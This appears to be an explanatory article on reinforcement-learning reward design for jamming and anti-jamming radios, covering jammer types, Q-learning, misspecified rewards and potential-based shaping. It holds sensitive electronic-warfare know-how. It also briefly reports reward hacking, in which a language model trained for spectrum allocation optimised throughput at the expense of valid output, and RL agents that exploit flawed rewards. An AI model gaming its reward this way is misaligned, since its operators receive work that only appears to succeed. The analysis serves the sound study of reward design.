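# Reward design and testing for reinforcement learning in jamming and anti-jamming

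## Jamming and anti-jamming as a learning problem

Jamming is the deliberate transmission of radio energy to stop someone else's receiver from working. Anti-jamming is whatever the other side does to keep it working. Both belong to electronic warfare, which the Congressional Research Service's *Ground Electronic Warfare* describes as using the airwaves to detect, listen to, jam and deceive an enemy's radars and radio links, and defending against attempts to do the same. Haigh (2026) explains in *Cognitive RF Systems* that a radio's jammer tries to overpower the transmissions the radio receives from others, while a radar's jammer tries to confuse the echoes of the radar's own signal.

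For most of its history, anti-jamming has relied on responses that engineers wrote in advance. Analysts study an enemy's emitters, then update the software on the aircraft or ship. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a study for the research institute RAND, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) concluded that US Air Force systems need to make such changes in seconds to minutes to keep up with the most advanced threats, far faster than the existing process allows. This need for speed explains the interest in reinforcement learning, in which a radio or radar learns its own responses by trial and error.

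### Jammers, and what the defender can change

*Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (Pirayesh and Zeng, 2021) surveys the common types of jammer. A constant jammer transmits all the time, which is effective but wastes energy. A random jammer alternates between transmitting in bursts and sleeping. A sweeping jammer lacks the hardware to cover the whole band at once, so it switches quickly from channel to channel. In one analysis in the survey, a sweeping jammer cut total Wi-Fi throughput by more than 65% in the 2.4 GHz band, which has only three non-overlapping channels.

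A reactive jammer listens first and transmits only when it detects a signal. This saves energy, but against Wi-Fi the jammer has to switch from listening to transmitting in about 4 microseconds, the length of one symbol. According to *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015), a reactive jammer also becomes ineffective if fading or an obstacle weakens the target's signal at the jammer's antenna.

Predictive jammers use the defender's past behaviour to guess its next move. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (2026) describes a jammer that keeps a running count of how often a drone link moves from each of 16 channels to each other channel, and concentrates on the most frequent moves. The paper calls this jammer "reactive". *Two-dimensional Anti-jamming Mobile Communication Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2017) uses the same word for a jammer that measures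 the energy on a few channels and attacks the active one. These are very different opponents, so a success rate against "a reactive jammer" means little without the paper's definition of the term.

The defender's most obvious defense is frequency hopping, which means changing the channel from one time slot to the next. In a hardware experiment that Pirayesh and Zeng report, reactive jamming cut a Wi-Fi network's throughput by 80%, but with hopping the network kept 60% of its unjammed throughput. A radar can likewise change its carrier frequency between pulses. The defender can also adjust its transmit power. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the jammer transmits when the power it receives exceeds a threshold, so a stronger signal is easier to decode but also easier for the jammer to detect. The defender in that paper also chooses its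 modulation, which determines how many bits each symbol carries. Using more bits per symbol carries more data but tolerates less interference. Xiao and colleagues let a mobile device leave the area, which is much more burdensome than changing channels. Haigh counts more than 1,000 controllable parameters in a single transceiver, while the learning agents in the studies above control one or two.

Nearly all of this work scores a slot by the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio, or SINR:

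$$\text{SINR}=\frac{P\,h}{\sigma+P_J\,h_J}$$

Here $P$ is the defender's transmit power, $h$ is the fraction of it that reaches the receiver, $\sigma$ is the noise power, and $P_J h_J$ is the jamming power that arrives on the same channel (zero if the jammer is on another channel). The Shannon rate, $\log_2(1+\text{SINR})$, is the greatest number of bits per second that each hertz of bandwidth can carry reliably. At an SINR of 15, the limit is 4 bits. *A hidden anti-jamming method based on deep reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) simulates a 1-watt signal against a 10-watt jammer. If both arrive equally weakened and noise is negligible, the SINR is 0.1 and the limit falls to about 0.14 bits (own calculation). Because the rate is logarithmic, improving the SINR in an already good slot adds little to it.

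### One slot of a hopping radio

Wang and colleagues' simulation illustrates how reinforcement learning works. The radio has ten channels, measures the spectrum every millisecond and can change channel at the start of each 10-millisecond slot. The state, $s$, is its record of the power on each channel over the 100 milliseconds before the slot. The action, $a$, is the channel it picks. After the radio transmits, the receiver calculates a reward, $r$, which rises with the SINR (their version adds a bonus for being hard to track). The spectrum record at the end of the slot is the next state, $s'$. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and training looks for the policy with the largest total reward over time.

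Q-learning does this by keeping an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each slot it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much rewards in later slots count. Suppose the estimate for channel 3 is 2.0, the reward for the slot is 1, and the best estimate in the new state is 2.5. With $\gamma=0.8$, the value Wang and colleagues used, the bracket is $1+0.8\times2.5-2.0=1.0$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate rises to 2.1. The radio usually uses the channel with the highest estimate, but it occasionally picks one at random because otherwise it could not detect improvement in a channel it had stopped using.

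These estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof assumes that the probability of each outcome stays fixed, which is no longer true when a jammer changes its strategy.

A table of estimates also quickly becomes too large to be practical. Wang and colleagues' state is a grid of 10 by 100 measurements, and even if each measurement could take only two values, the table would need $2^{1000}$ rows. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns one estimate per action. Training stores past slots, draws random samples from them, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Training on one state therefore also changes the estimates for similar states.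 In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, training stops once the error falls below a threshold, and the policy then stays fixed even if the jammer changes its behavior.

### The value of the guessing game

Without fading, costs and differences between channels, each slot is a guessing game. The defender and the jammer each pick one of $N$ channels without seeing the other's pick, and the slot succeeds if the picks differ. The game is zero-sum because the jammer gains every slot the defender loses. Its value is the success rate that the defender can guarantee, and that the jammer can hold the defender to, whatever the other side does. It can be found in two steps.

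1. Let the defender draw its channel uniformly at random, afresh in every slot. Whatever channel the jammer picks, and however long it has studied the defender's past, the picks match with probability $1/N$. So the defender can guarantee a success rate of $1-1/N$.
2. Let the jammer draw uniformly at random instead. Whatever channel the defender picks, by whatever method, the picks again match with probability $1/N$. So the jammer can hold any defender to $1-1/N$.

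The two bounds are equal, so the value of the game is $1-1/N$, which is 93.75% with 16 channels. If the jammer covers $m$ channels at once, the same argument gives $1-m/N$.

This small result does a lot of work in judging a trained policy. Random hopping needs no training and gets 93.75% against every opponent that the game allows. No amount of learning beats that figure against a jammer that is itself uniformly random. A DQN that scores 99% on 16 channels has therefore found a pattern in the particular jammer it faced, which may be well worth having, but the score is partly a fact about that jammer. And a policy that exploits a pattern usually has one of its own. If its choice of channel is fully predictable, a jammer that has learned the rule can hit every slot and take the success rate to zero. (The shortfall from the game value against the worst such opponent is the policy's exploitability.)

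The result's most fragile assumption is that the jammer commits before it can see the hop. In *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026), the jammer fixes its set of channels before the transmitter forms its policy and draws a channel. This model doesn't cover a jammer fast enough to find the signal and follow it within the slot. If such a jammer needed 1 millisecond to do so in a 10-millisecond slot, it could jam nine tenths of every slot, however random the hops. Random hopping also fails if the jammer gets the secret sequence that the transmitter and receiver share in order to hop together.

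Unequal channels also change the defender's best strategy. If two channels are worth 1 and 0.5 when clear and nothing when jammed, uniform hopping guarantees an average of only 0.25, because the jammer can stay on the better channel. The defender does best by using the better channel only one time in three, because the jammer has more to gain by blocking it. This guarantees an average of 1/3 whichever channel is jammed.

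The reward can also penalise hopping. In *Anti-Jamming Games in Multi-Band Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, Im and Lee (2021) reward the defender for each successful slot, penalise it for each jammed slot and each hop, and let the two sides take turns improving their strategies. The defender should respond to a random jammer by staying on its channel until it is jammed, because hopping incurs a penalty without making it safer. The jammer should then sweep the channels, which reaches all of them in the fewest slots. The defender should respond to the sweep by hopping after a set number of successful slots, before the sweep arrives. Im and Lee prove that these alternating improvements reach an equilibrium after a few rounds, assuming that the defender never learns the order of the sweep. They concede that it might, given enough time, and go on to analyse jammers with unpredictable patterns.

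### Three ways a trained policy goes wrong

A reward is misspecified when it ranks behaviours differently from the mission it stands for. Xiao and colleagues reward the SINR minus costs, whereas Wang and colleagues reward the logarithm of the SINR. If one link gets an SINR of 30 in one slot and 0 in the next, and another gets 14 in both, the first link earns more under Xiao and colleagues' reward, 30 against 28 ignoring costs. By the Shannon rate, however, the second link carries more data, about 7.8 bits per hertz against 5.0 (own calculation). An agent can therefore maximise Xiao and colleagues' reward and still deliver less data.

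A non-stationary opponent is one whose behaviour changes over time, for example because it learns. The transition-counting jammer in the drone study is non-stationary because each hop changes the counts it acts on. The threshold jammer in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* is also non-stationary, since it switches between a low and a high threshold depending on the result of its last attempt. A policy trained against one version of such a jammer may face a different version once deployed. If both sides learn at once, each side's changes keep making the other's experience out of date.

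The simulator gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on real radios. Simulators can omit both attacks and hardware delays that real radios face. Xiao and colleagues, for example, assume for simplicity that the jammer cannot block the feedback channel on which the receiver reports the SINR. For hardware delays, Im and Lee cite a settling time of about 7.6 milliseconds after a channel change for one Wi-Fi chipset. A radio with that chipset, changing channel in each of Wang and colleagues' 10-millisecond slots, would spend about three quarters of its time waiting for the hardware to settle (own calculation).

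All three make the link work worse than its training curve suggested, but each needs a different fix. Telling them apart requires tests that change the measure of success, the jammer and the radio one at a time.

### From game theory to deep networks, and back

The field began with the game. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2010), in *A stochastic game model for jamming in multi-channel cognitive radio systems*, modelled jamming as a zero-sum game that moves from state to state as licensed users of the band come and go. Around 2011 researchers began to solve such games by learning, with a variant called minimax-Q. *A Survey on Applications of Model-Free Strategy Learning in Cognitive Wireless Networks* (2015) describes how it works. The estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ covers the opponent's action $o$ as well, and the maximum in the update gives way to the value of a small game:

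$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{o}\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(s,a,o)$$

The defender looks for the mix of actions $\pi$ with the best worst-case outcome. In the simple channel game, this is uniform hopping. Gwon, Dastangoo and colleagues (2013), from Harvard and the US defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, extended the approach to two networks that each communicate and jam. They found minimax-Q better suited to an aggressive environment than Nash-Q, a related method that seeks an equilibrium without assuming that the players' interests are opposed. Dastangoo, Fossa and Gwon (2014) published a version in the laboratory's journal, framing it as a hypothetical contest between blue and red forces.

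The DQN methods of 2017 and 2018 could handle much larger states, but they dropped the worst-case assumption about the jammer. Xiao and colleagues still describe a zero-sum game between device and jammers, but their update uses the ordinary maximum, with no minimum over the jammers' possible actions. This treats the jammers as part of the environment. Such training aims at a best response, the strategy that does best against the one jammer in the simulator, and it carries no guarantee against any other. Wang and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2020, when they noted that a radio that only dodges leaves a history for the jammer to learn from. They tried to fix that with a bonus for being hard to track.

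*Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (2025) combines a DQN with a rough forecast of the spectrum, and aims to beat the equilibrium strategy by exploiting the jammer it faces. Chen and Zhou (September 2026) limit such exploitation. Their system blends a learner that pools data across all conditions with one that specialises, and an optional safe mode caps the probability of a hit in each slot, measured against uniform random hopping. In their simulations, the blend kept 95.5% of the specialist's advantage where conditions visibly switched, and avoided 77.7% of the harm the specialist did in a setting chosen to make it fail. The cap is exact because the transmitter can see the jammer's predicted channel preferences before it hops, which a real jammer is unlikely to reveal.

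Military programmes have run alongside this research, but little of their work, including trial results, has been published. The US defence research agency DARPA started Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare in 2010, to learn automatically how to jam unfamiliar radio links, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures in 2012, to do the same against radars with unknown behaviour. Both were on the jammer's side. *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) reported that some learning tools had reached testing and evaluation but that full operational use "has not happened yet". Published work on learned anti-jamming policies consists mostly of simulations, and in most of them the same people wrote the defender, the jammer and the radio channel between them.

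## Writing the reward and checking it before training

A learning agent maximises whatever number its designer writes down, so mistakes in that number are cheapest to find before training starts. Most anti-jamming rewards are versions of one sum, calculated for each slot:

$$r = R - c_J\,J - c_E\,P - c_W\,W$$

Here $R$ is the data rate, $J$ is 1 if the jammer hit the slot and 0 if not, $P$ is the transmit power, and $W$ is 1 if the radio switched channel and 0 if not. The weights $c_J$, $c_E$ and $c_W$ convert jamming, energy and switching into units of data rate.

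### What each term buys

The rate term makes the agent deliver data. As a logarithm of the SINR, it favours a steady link over occasional peaks.

A jammed slot already earns a low rate, so a separate jamming penalty counts the same loss twice unless jamming harms the mission beyond the loss of that slot's data. It may well do so, since a radar that misses a few echoes can lose track of its target. But the designer should be able to name the extra harm and set the penalty to match it.

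*Jam Sessions* (2019) rewards the jammer for the throughput it destroys and subtracts a fixed penalty for each unit of energy it uses. A defender can subtract the same kind of penalty from its rate. With transmit power $P$, noise power $\sigma$ and no signal loss, the rate is $\log_2(1+P/\sigma)$, and a small increase in power adds $1/((\sigma+P)\ln 2)$ bits per unit of power. The agent should raise its power until that gain falls to the penalty per unit.

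A penalty on transmit power can affect clear and jammed slots very differently. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, by Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (October 2025), uses a noise power of 0.1 and a maximum transmit power of 1. On a clear channel, the marginal gain falls from 14.4 bits per unit of power at zero power to 1.3 at full power, so a penalty of 1 per unit still leaves full power as the best choice. In a slot with jamming power of 50, the gain never exceeds 0.03, so the same penalty makes silence the best choice whenever the agent expects jamming (own calculation).

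The switching penalty $c_W$ represents the time a radio loses while it retunes. For the Wi-Fi chipset that Im and Lee cite, with 10-millisecond slots, $c_W$ should be about 0.76 of the slot's rate. If a jammed slot carries no data and the agent looks only one slot ahead, a hop raises the expected reward when it lowers the chance of jamming by more than $c_W/(R+c_J)$. If $c_W$ is too high, the agent stays on its channel even when a jammer is likely to find it there.

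Some designers also penalize the distance of a frequency hop. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a radar against a jammer that creates false targets. A valid hop earns a reward of 30, minus a penalty of $c$ times the hop's length in frequency steps. The penalty has a minimum, so all short hops are penalized equally.

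### When silence is the best policy

Suppose a clear slot earns +1, a jammed slot earns −2 and a silent slot earns 0. If the chance of being jammed is $p$, sending earns on average

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-2) = 1-3p$$

This is positive only if $p$ is below 1/3. Under heavier jamming, the agent maximises its reward by never sending. If the jammer hits half of all slots, a link that keeps sending delivers data in the other half but scores −0.5 per slot, while a silent link delivers nothing and scores 0.

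An ordinary jammer can reach or cross that threshold. A jammer that covers six of 16 channels at once hits 37.5% of slots against uniform random hopping. In the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band, a jammer that covers one of the three non-overlapping channels puts the hopper exactly at the point of indifference.

If a transmitter earns $+a$ in a clear slot and $-b$ in a jammed one, its average reward falls to zero when the chance of jamming reaches $a/(a+b)$. Wang, Han and colleagues give their radar +30 when noise jamming misses its signal and −100 when the jamming covers it completely. If that radar could also stay silent for a reward of 0, and ignoring partial jamming, staying silent would earn more on average once the chance of being jammed passed 30/130, or 23% (own calculation).

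The ratio of penalty to reward matters only if the agent can do something other than transmit, such as wait. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* uses almost the same numbers as the example, −2 for a jammed slot and about +1 for a clear one, but its agent must always choose one of 16 channels. Maximising the expected reward, $1-3p$, then means minimising the jamming probability $p$, and a penalty of 20 would lead to the same best policy. If someone later adds a "wait" action, the ratio starts to matter, and a reward that worked without that action can fail.

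Waiting is commonly given a reward of zero. *QoS and Jamming-Aware Wireless Networking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this for network nodes that can transmit, receive, jam or wait. Zero is sometimes the right choice, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for EH-Enabled Cognitive-IoT Under Jamming Attacks* by Abdolkhani, Abdel Khalek and Hamouda (2025), which studies a battery-powered device that can either send data or harvest energy from radio signals, including the jammer's. Sending within the constraints earns the data rate, harvesting earns 0, and breaking a constraint, for example by sending during an attack, earns a penalty $-\phi$. Harvesting needs no bonus because the stored energy powers transmissions in later slots, and Q-learning includes the rewards from those transmissions in the value of harvesting.

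Staying silent does no harm in that design because the device senses at the start of each slot whether the jammer is active, so $p$ is either 0 or 1. With an unreliable sensor, $p$ could fall anywhere between, and the device would do better to transmit only when $p$ was below $R/(R+\phi)$. A large $\phi$, chosen to make the constraint strict, would then keep the device silent even when jamming was unlikely.

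A silent agent may also be stuck in that policy. With four channels and a jammer that covers two at a time in a fixed rotation, an agent that knew the rotation could earn +1 in every slot. But early in training the agent picks channels at random, gets hit half the time and averages −0.5 when it sends. If its neural network has not yet learned to tell the states apart, the agent can learn to avoid sending in all of them. It then rarely sends, so it gets little of the experience that would correct the mistake.

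The remedy is to penalize silence for the traffic it fails to deliver. If a silent slot earns $-d$, sending has the higher expected reward as long as the chance of being jammed is below $(1+d)/3$. At $d=1$ the link keeps sending until the jammer hits two slots in three, and at $d=2$ it always sends. The right value depends on the mission. A link carrying a distress call should have a high $d$, and a radio that must not reveal its position may need $d=0$.

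### One jammed link, two scores

Sagduyu and colleagues score the same jammed link with two different rewards. Their jammer's detection threshold is 0.4 after a slot it jammed, which saves energy, and 0.2 after a slot it did not jam, which makes it more sensitive. The jammer switches between two locations every 5,000 episodes. In the first, it receives half of the transmitted power, and its own signal reaches the receiver with a power of 100. In the second, it receives all of the transmitted power, but its signal reaches the receiver with a power of only 50.

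The defender observes only whether the jammer hit the last slot, and chooses among 101 power levels from 0 to 1. It learns by tabular Q-learning over 20,000 episodes of 200 slots, with the share of random choices going from 100% at the start to 1% at the end. The baseline is a link that always transmits at full power. The jammer receives either 0.5 or 1 of that power, and both values are above both thresholds, so a jammer with a noiseless detector hits the baseline link in every slot.

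In the first experiment, the reward is the Shannon rate. The agent learns to keep its power just low enough that the jammer doesn't detect it. When the jammer moves to a position with better reception, the jamming rate rises sharply, and the agent lowers its power within a few episodes.

In the second experiment the agent also chooses the modulation, from $M=2$ to $M=64$ signal points, and the reward is a throughput formula in which BER is the bit error rate, the fraction of bits that arrive wrong:

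$$r=\log_2(M)\,(1-\text{BER})$$

A third experiment keeps this reward and adds a second channel. The jammer stays on a channel with probability 0.8 after hitting a transmission there, and leaves with probability 0.8 otherwise. The fixed link now changes channel periodically. The table gives total rewards at three levels of noise in the jammer's detector.

| Experiment and reward | Detector noise | Learned policy | Fixed link |
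|---|---|---|---|
| Power only, Shannon rate | 0 | 36,552.44 | 428.54 |
| | 0.0001 | 34,849.52 | 428.54 |
| | 0.001 | 31,264.54 | 717.91 |
| Power and modulation, throughput formula | 0 | 37,053.69 | 12,059.80 |
| | 0.0001 | 36,055.70 | 12,059.80 |
| | 0.001 | 33,905.70 | 12,272.49 |
| Two channels, throughput formula | 0 | 43,736.50 | 22,195.21 |
| | 0.0001 | 43,057.46 | 22,195.21 |
| | 0.001 | 41,183.54 | 22,461.99 |

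Detector noise hurts the learned policy, which operates just under the threshold, and slightly helps the fixed link, which the jammer now occasionally misses. Sagduyu and colleagues also tried a DQN that takes the total received power as input instead of the one-bit jamming report. It scored lower (35,972.87 on one channel and 39,439.82 on two), which they attribute to the network's approximation and the greater variation in received power.

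Each total is the sum of the average per-slot rewards from the 20,000 episodes. The fixed link's result confirms this. Its Shannon rate is 0.0143 with the jammer in one place and 0.0285 with it in the other, and multiplying the mean of the two by 20,000 gives the published total of 428.54.

The physical situation of the fixed link is the same in both single-channel experiments when the detector is noiseless, because the link transmits at full power and the jammer hits it in every slot. The Shannon reward gives it 0.021 bits per second per hertz in each slot, and the throughput formula gives it 0.603 (own calculation), which is 28 times the most that the link could reliably carry. The choice of reward also changes the apparent benefit of learning, since the learned policy beats the fixed link by a factor of 85 under the Shannon reward and a factor of 3 under the throughput formula.

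Sagduyu and colleagues noticed the difference and explained that the throughput measure does not fall towards zero at low SINR as the Shannon rate does. This happens because the formula counts lucky guesses as delivered bits. A receiver that tossed a coin for every bit would get half of them right, and the formula would count that half as throughput, even though nobody can use those bits without knowing which ones are right.

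Information theory has a correction for this. If each bit arrives wrong with probability BER, independently of the others, the information it carries is $1-H(\text{BER})$, where

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain the receiver remains about the bit. Replacing $1-\text{BER}$ with $1-H(\text{BER})$ gives the reward $\log_2(M)\,(1-H(\text{BER}))$. An error-free bit still counts as 1, and a coin toss counts as 0. With one bit per symbol, textbook formulas put the jammed fixed link's error rate at 44% in one position of the jammer and 42% in the other. The original formula would give it about 0.57, and the corrected one gives 0.014, which is below the Shannon limit of 0.021, as it has to be (own calculation). One detail needs care in code. $1-H(q)$ rises again for error rates above 0.5, since a receiver that was always wrong could simply flip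 its bits, so the designer should cap the rate at 0.5.

This matters because the original formula has a bad optimum. With $M=64$ each symbol carries six bits, and random guessing gets half of them right, which scores 3. An agent could transmit 64-point symbols into heavy jamming, deliver practically nothing and collect about 60,000 over the whole run, compared with 37,054 for the learned policy (own calculation). Sagduyu and colleagues' agent mostly chose 4 or 8 points instead. Q-learning had ample opportunity to find the larger score, so their simulator probably penalizes errors more heavily than the printed formula implies. Anyone who reimplements the printed formula with a true bit error rate should expect an agent to exploit it this way.

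### A reward with a reason for each clause

Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, give unusually explicit reasons for their reward. They study several radars that share a 100 MHz band with each other and with ordinary radio traffic. Nobody is trying to jam the radars, but the problem is similar to anti-jamming because each radar must find clean spectrum while others move around the band. A radar sends one pulse, listens for echoes during the next 19 time steps, and then chooses a centre frequency and bandwidth for its next pulse.

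The reward for the pulse is the bandwidth that collides with nobody, minus 30.3 times the bandwidth that does collide. The other clauses each close off a particular way of gaming that score or of harming the radar:

- Transmitting outside the band counts as a collision, so an agent gains nothing by leaning over the edge.
- Only clean bandwidth earns anything, which stops an agent from covering the whole band and keeping the credit for the parts where it collides.
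- An agent pays nothing for leaving part of a gap unused. A penalty for that would encourage it to fill the spaces between other radars' pulses.
- A radar owns its frequencies until its next pulse. An agent that slips in between two pulses pays for a collision, and the owner does not.
- An agent also pays a small amount, a thirtieth of the usual collision price per time step, while it listens on frequencies that someone else is using. The intruder's signal hurts the listener's echoes, so this clause pushes agents towards places where others leave them alone.
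- Changes in bandwidth or centre frequency within a burst of 256 pulses cost 0.5 per unit. Such changes blur the radar's measurement of a target's speed.

Over 19 steps, the small listening penalty adds up to 63% of the penalty for a collision during the pulse (own calculation). Elliott and colleagues chose the divisor of 30 so that the sum would not dominate the score.

They compared learning agents with two simple rules. Sense-and-avoid looks at the latest snapshot of the spectrum and transmits in the widest free gap. The random static rule picks a frequency and bandwidth once and never changes them. The learners were a DQN, an agent trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in limited steps, and the paper's own method, M-FOS, in which a genetic algorithm tunes the learning settings. These are the average rewards for a single radar among recorded or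 simulated traffic:

| Traffic | Sense-and-avoid | Random static | PPO | DQN | M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar research centre, 2.4–2.5 GHz | 0.162 | −0.362 | −0.862 | −0.295 | −0.106 |
| Radar research centre, 2.59–2.69 GHz | −0.064 | −1.326 | −3.061 | −0.729 | −1.067 |
| Simulation | −0.109 | −0.995 | −1.568 | −0.577 | −0.381 |
| Memorial Union, 2.4–2.5 GHz | 0.046 | −0.683 | −0.967 | −0.547 | −0.494 |
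| Memorial Union, 2.59–2.69 GHz | 0.046 | −0.683 | −0.068 | −0.666 | −0.322 |

(The two simple rules score almost exactly the same in both Memorial Union bands. That would be a strange coincidence for different recordings, so the last two rows may not be independent.)

Sense-and-avoid earns the highest reward in every row of the table, but it changes its bandwidth by 17 to 19 MHz and its centre frequency by 13 to 17 MHz from one pulse to the next. Elliott and colleagues say that this may be unacceptable for many radars of this kind. The reward is therefore misspecified, because it favours a policy that its own designers doubt they could use. They considered raising the penalty for such changes, but found that very high penalties discourage the learning agents from exploring.

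Every learned agent also averages below zero. A radar that never transmitted would have no collisions and score 0, better than all of them. The experiment rules this out by requiring a bandwidth of at least about 10 MHz. When three M-FOS radars shared the band, their average bandwidth was 9.96 MHz, exactly the minimum, in at least three of the five settings. The collision penalty is large enough that a pulse scores below zero as soon as 3.2% of its bandwidth collides (own calculation), so an agent that cannot be sure of finding a free gap in the band does best to use the minimum bandwidth. The designer has to decide separately whether 10 MHz is enough for the radar's task, because the reward does not measure this.

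With five different agents in the band at once, the ranking changed. Sense-and-avoid totalled −125,317 in the 2.4 GHz recording, against −1,213 for M-FOS, because it kept moving into gaps that belonged to another radar but were idle at that instant. The random static rule totalled −7,713, better than the DQN's −11,894, and in the simulation it beat both the DQN and PPO. A rule that picks once and keeps its choice is about the weakest baseline there is, so a learned policy that loses to it has not learned much about sharing spectrum.

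### Four checks, in order

The easiest check is to score a few simple policies by hand, which takes a few minutes. Silence, full power, constant low power, random hopping and staying on one channel are usually enough. If a policy that nobody would deploy scores highest, the reward is wrong.

Sagduyu and colleagues' first experiment shows how much this can reveal even when the reward is sound. Their fixed link uses full power, which is close to the worst choice against a jammer that reacts to power. A constant power of 0.39 does far better. When the jammer receives half of it, 0.195 arrives, just under the lower threshold, and the link is never jammed. When the jammer receives all of it, it jams only every other slot, because each hit raises the threshold above 0.39. Over the whole run, this constant setting would total about 34,450 with a noiseless detector, and the learned policy's 36,552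 is only 6% better (own calculation). The learned policy's 85-fold gain over full power therefore mostly reflects how poorly full power performs, though the agent deserves some credit for finding its policy without being told the thresholds.

The next check compares the reward with a physical bound. A reward meant to measure delivered data must never exceed the link's Shannon rate. This check alone would have caught the error in the throughput formula. The best possible score against the given jammer is a tighter bound, and it shows how much a learned policy could still improve. In Sagduyu and colleagues' first experiment, the best policy always stays just under the lower threshold, with a power of 0.19 or 0.39 depending on where the jammer is, and would earn a total reward of about 38,290 (own calculation). The learned policy reached 95% of that, including the slots it spent exploring, so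 a more elaborate algorithm could add little.

Neither calculation can tell whether the reward reflects what the users of the link care about. For that, the designer can show operators pairs of recorded runs and ask which they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for the agreement between such preferences and a reward, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) writes it as

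$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the operators rank in the same order as the reward, and $Q$ is the number they rank in the opposite order. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the operators. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement. The operators do not need to rank every run.

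As an example, suppose three runs last 100 slots each and are scored with +1, −2 and 0 as before. Run A sends in every slot and the jammer hits 40. Run B sends in 50 slots and the jammer hits 10. Run C stays silent. Operators who need the data prefer A, which delivers 60 slots of data, then B, which delivers 40, then C. The rewards are −20 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C. The reward ranking matches the operators' ranking on one pair, B above C, and differs on the other two, so the coefficient is (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3.

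The coefficient covers only the runs that people have seen. Training will push the agent towards behaviour that earns a high reward, and that behaviour may be unlike any run in the sample. It therefore helps to include some odd runs on purpose, such as the silent link or the 64-point transmission whose bits are no better than random guesses.

The last check is to vary the weights and see whether the order of the runs changes. With a jamming penalty of $b$, run A earns $60-40b$, run B earns $40-10b$ and run C, which stays silent, earns 0. The order matches the operators' ranking for any $b$ below 2/3. Above 2/3, B overtakes A, above 1.5, C also overtakes A, and above 4, C comes first. A designer who picked 2 because it looked reasonable would be far outside the range that matches the operators' ranking, and one who picked 0.6 would be uncomfortably near its edge.

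The test is worth repeating with short training runs, because training can respond to weights in ways that such arithmetic does not predict. *LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access* (2026) trains a language model to allocate spectrum, with equal reward weights on valid output, throughput relative to a random allocation, and length of reasoning. Training remained stable under small changes to the weights, but doubling the weight on throughput could lead to reward hacking, in which the model optimized throughput at the expense of valid output.

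### Adding hints without changing the best policy

A reward that passes these checks may still be slow to learn from, for instance because the agent gets no feedback until the end of a long message. Designers then add intermediate rewards, a practice called reward shaping, but these can easily make a good reward favor the wrong behavior.

A bonus for each recovery from jamming can backfire against Sagduyu and colleagues' jammer, because getting jammed raises the jammer's threshold. When the jammer is in the place where it hears everything, the defender can stay unnoticed at a power of 0.19 and earn 1.54 in every slot. It can instead trigger the jammer in one slot, earning almost nothing, and send at 0.39 in the next for 2.29 plus the bonus. Staying unnoticed is better without a bonus, but with the paper's discount factor of 0.95, a bonus above about 0.83 makes it optimal to get jammed in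 every other slot (own calculation).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that says how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Adding up these terms over a run, with each slot discounted as usual, makes nearly everything cancel. The $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from one slot cancels the $-\Phi(s')$ from the next, and for a run without end and a bounded potential only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. (In a run that ends, the potential of the final state must be zero.) That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which policy is best.

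The recovery bonus can take this form if the potential is $b$ after a clear slot and 0 after a jammed one. The agent still gains $\gamma b$ when it recovers, but it now loses $b$ when the jammer hits it. Starting from a clear slot, provoking the jammer and then recovering adds $-b+\gamma^2 b$ over two slots. Staying clear for two slots adds $(\gamma b-b)+\gamma(\gamma b-b)$, which also equals $-b+\gamma^2 b$, so the bonus no longer gives the agent an incentive to get jammed.

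Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor and adding a constant, no change other than potential-based shaping is safe in every environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose estimates $Q(s,a)$ start out higher by $\Phi(s)$. This makes the theorem more intuitive, because the shaping acts like a change to the agent's initial estimates, which experience can correct.

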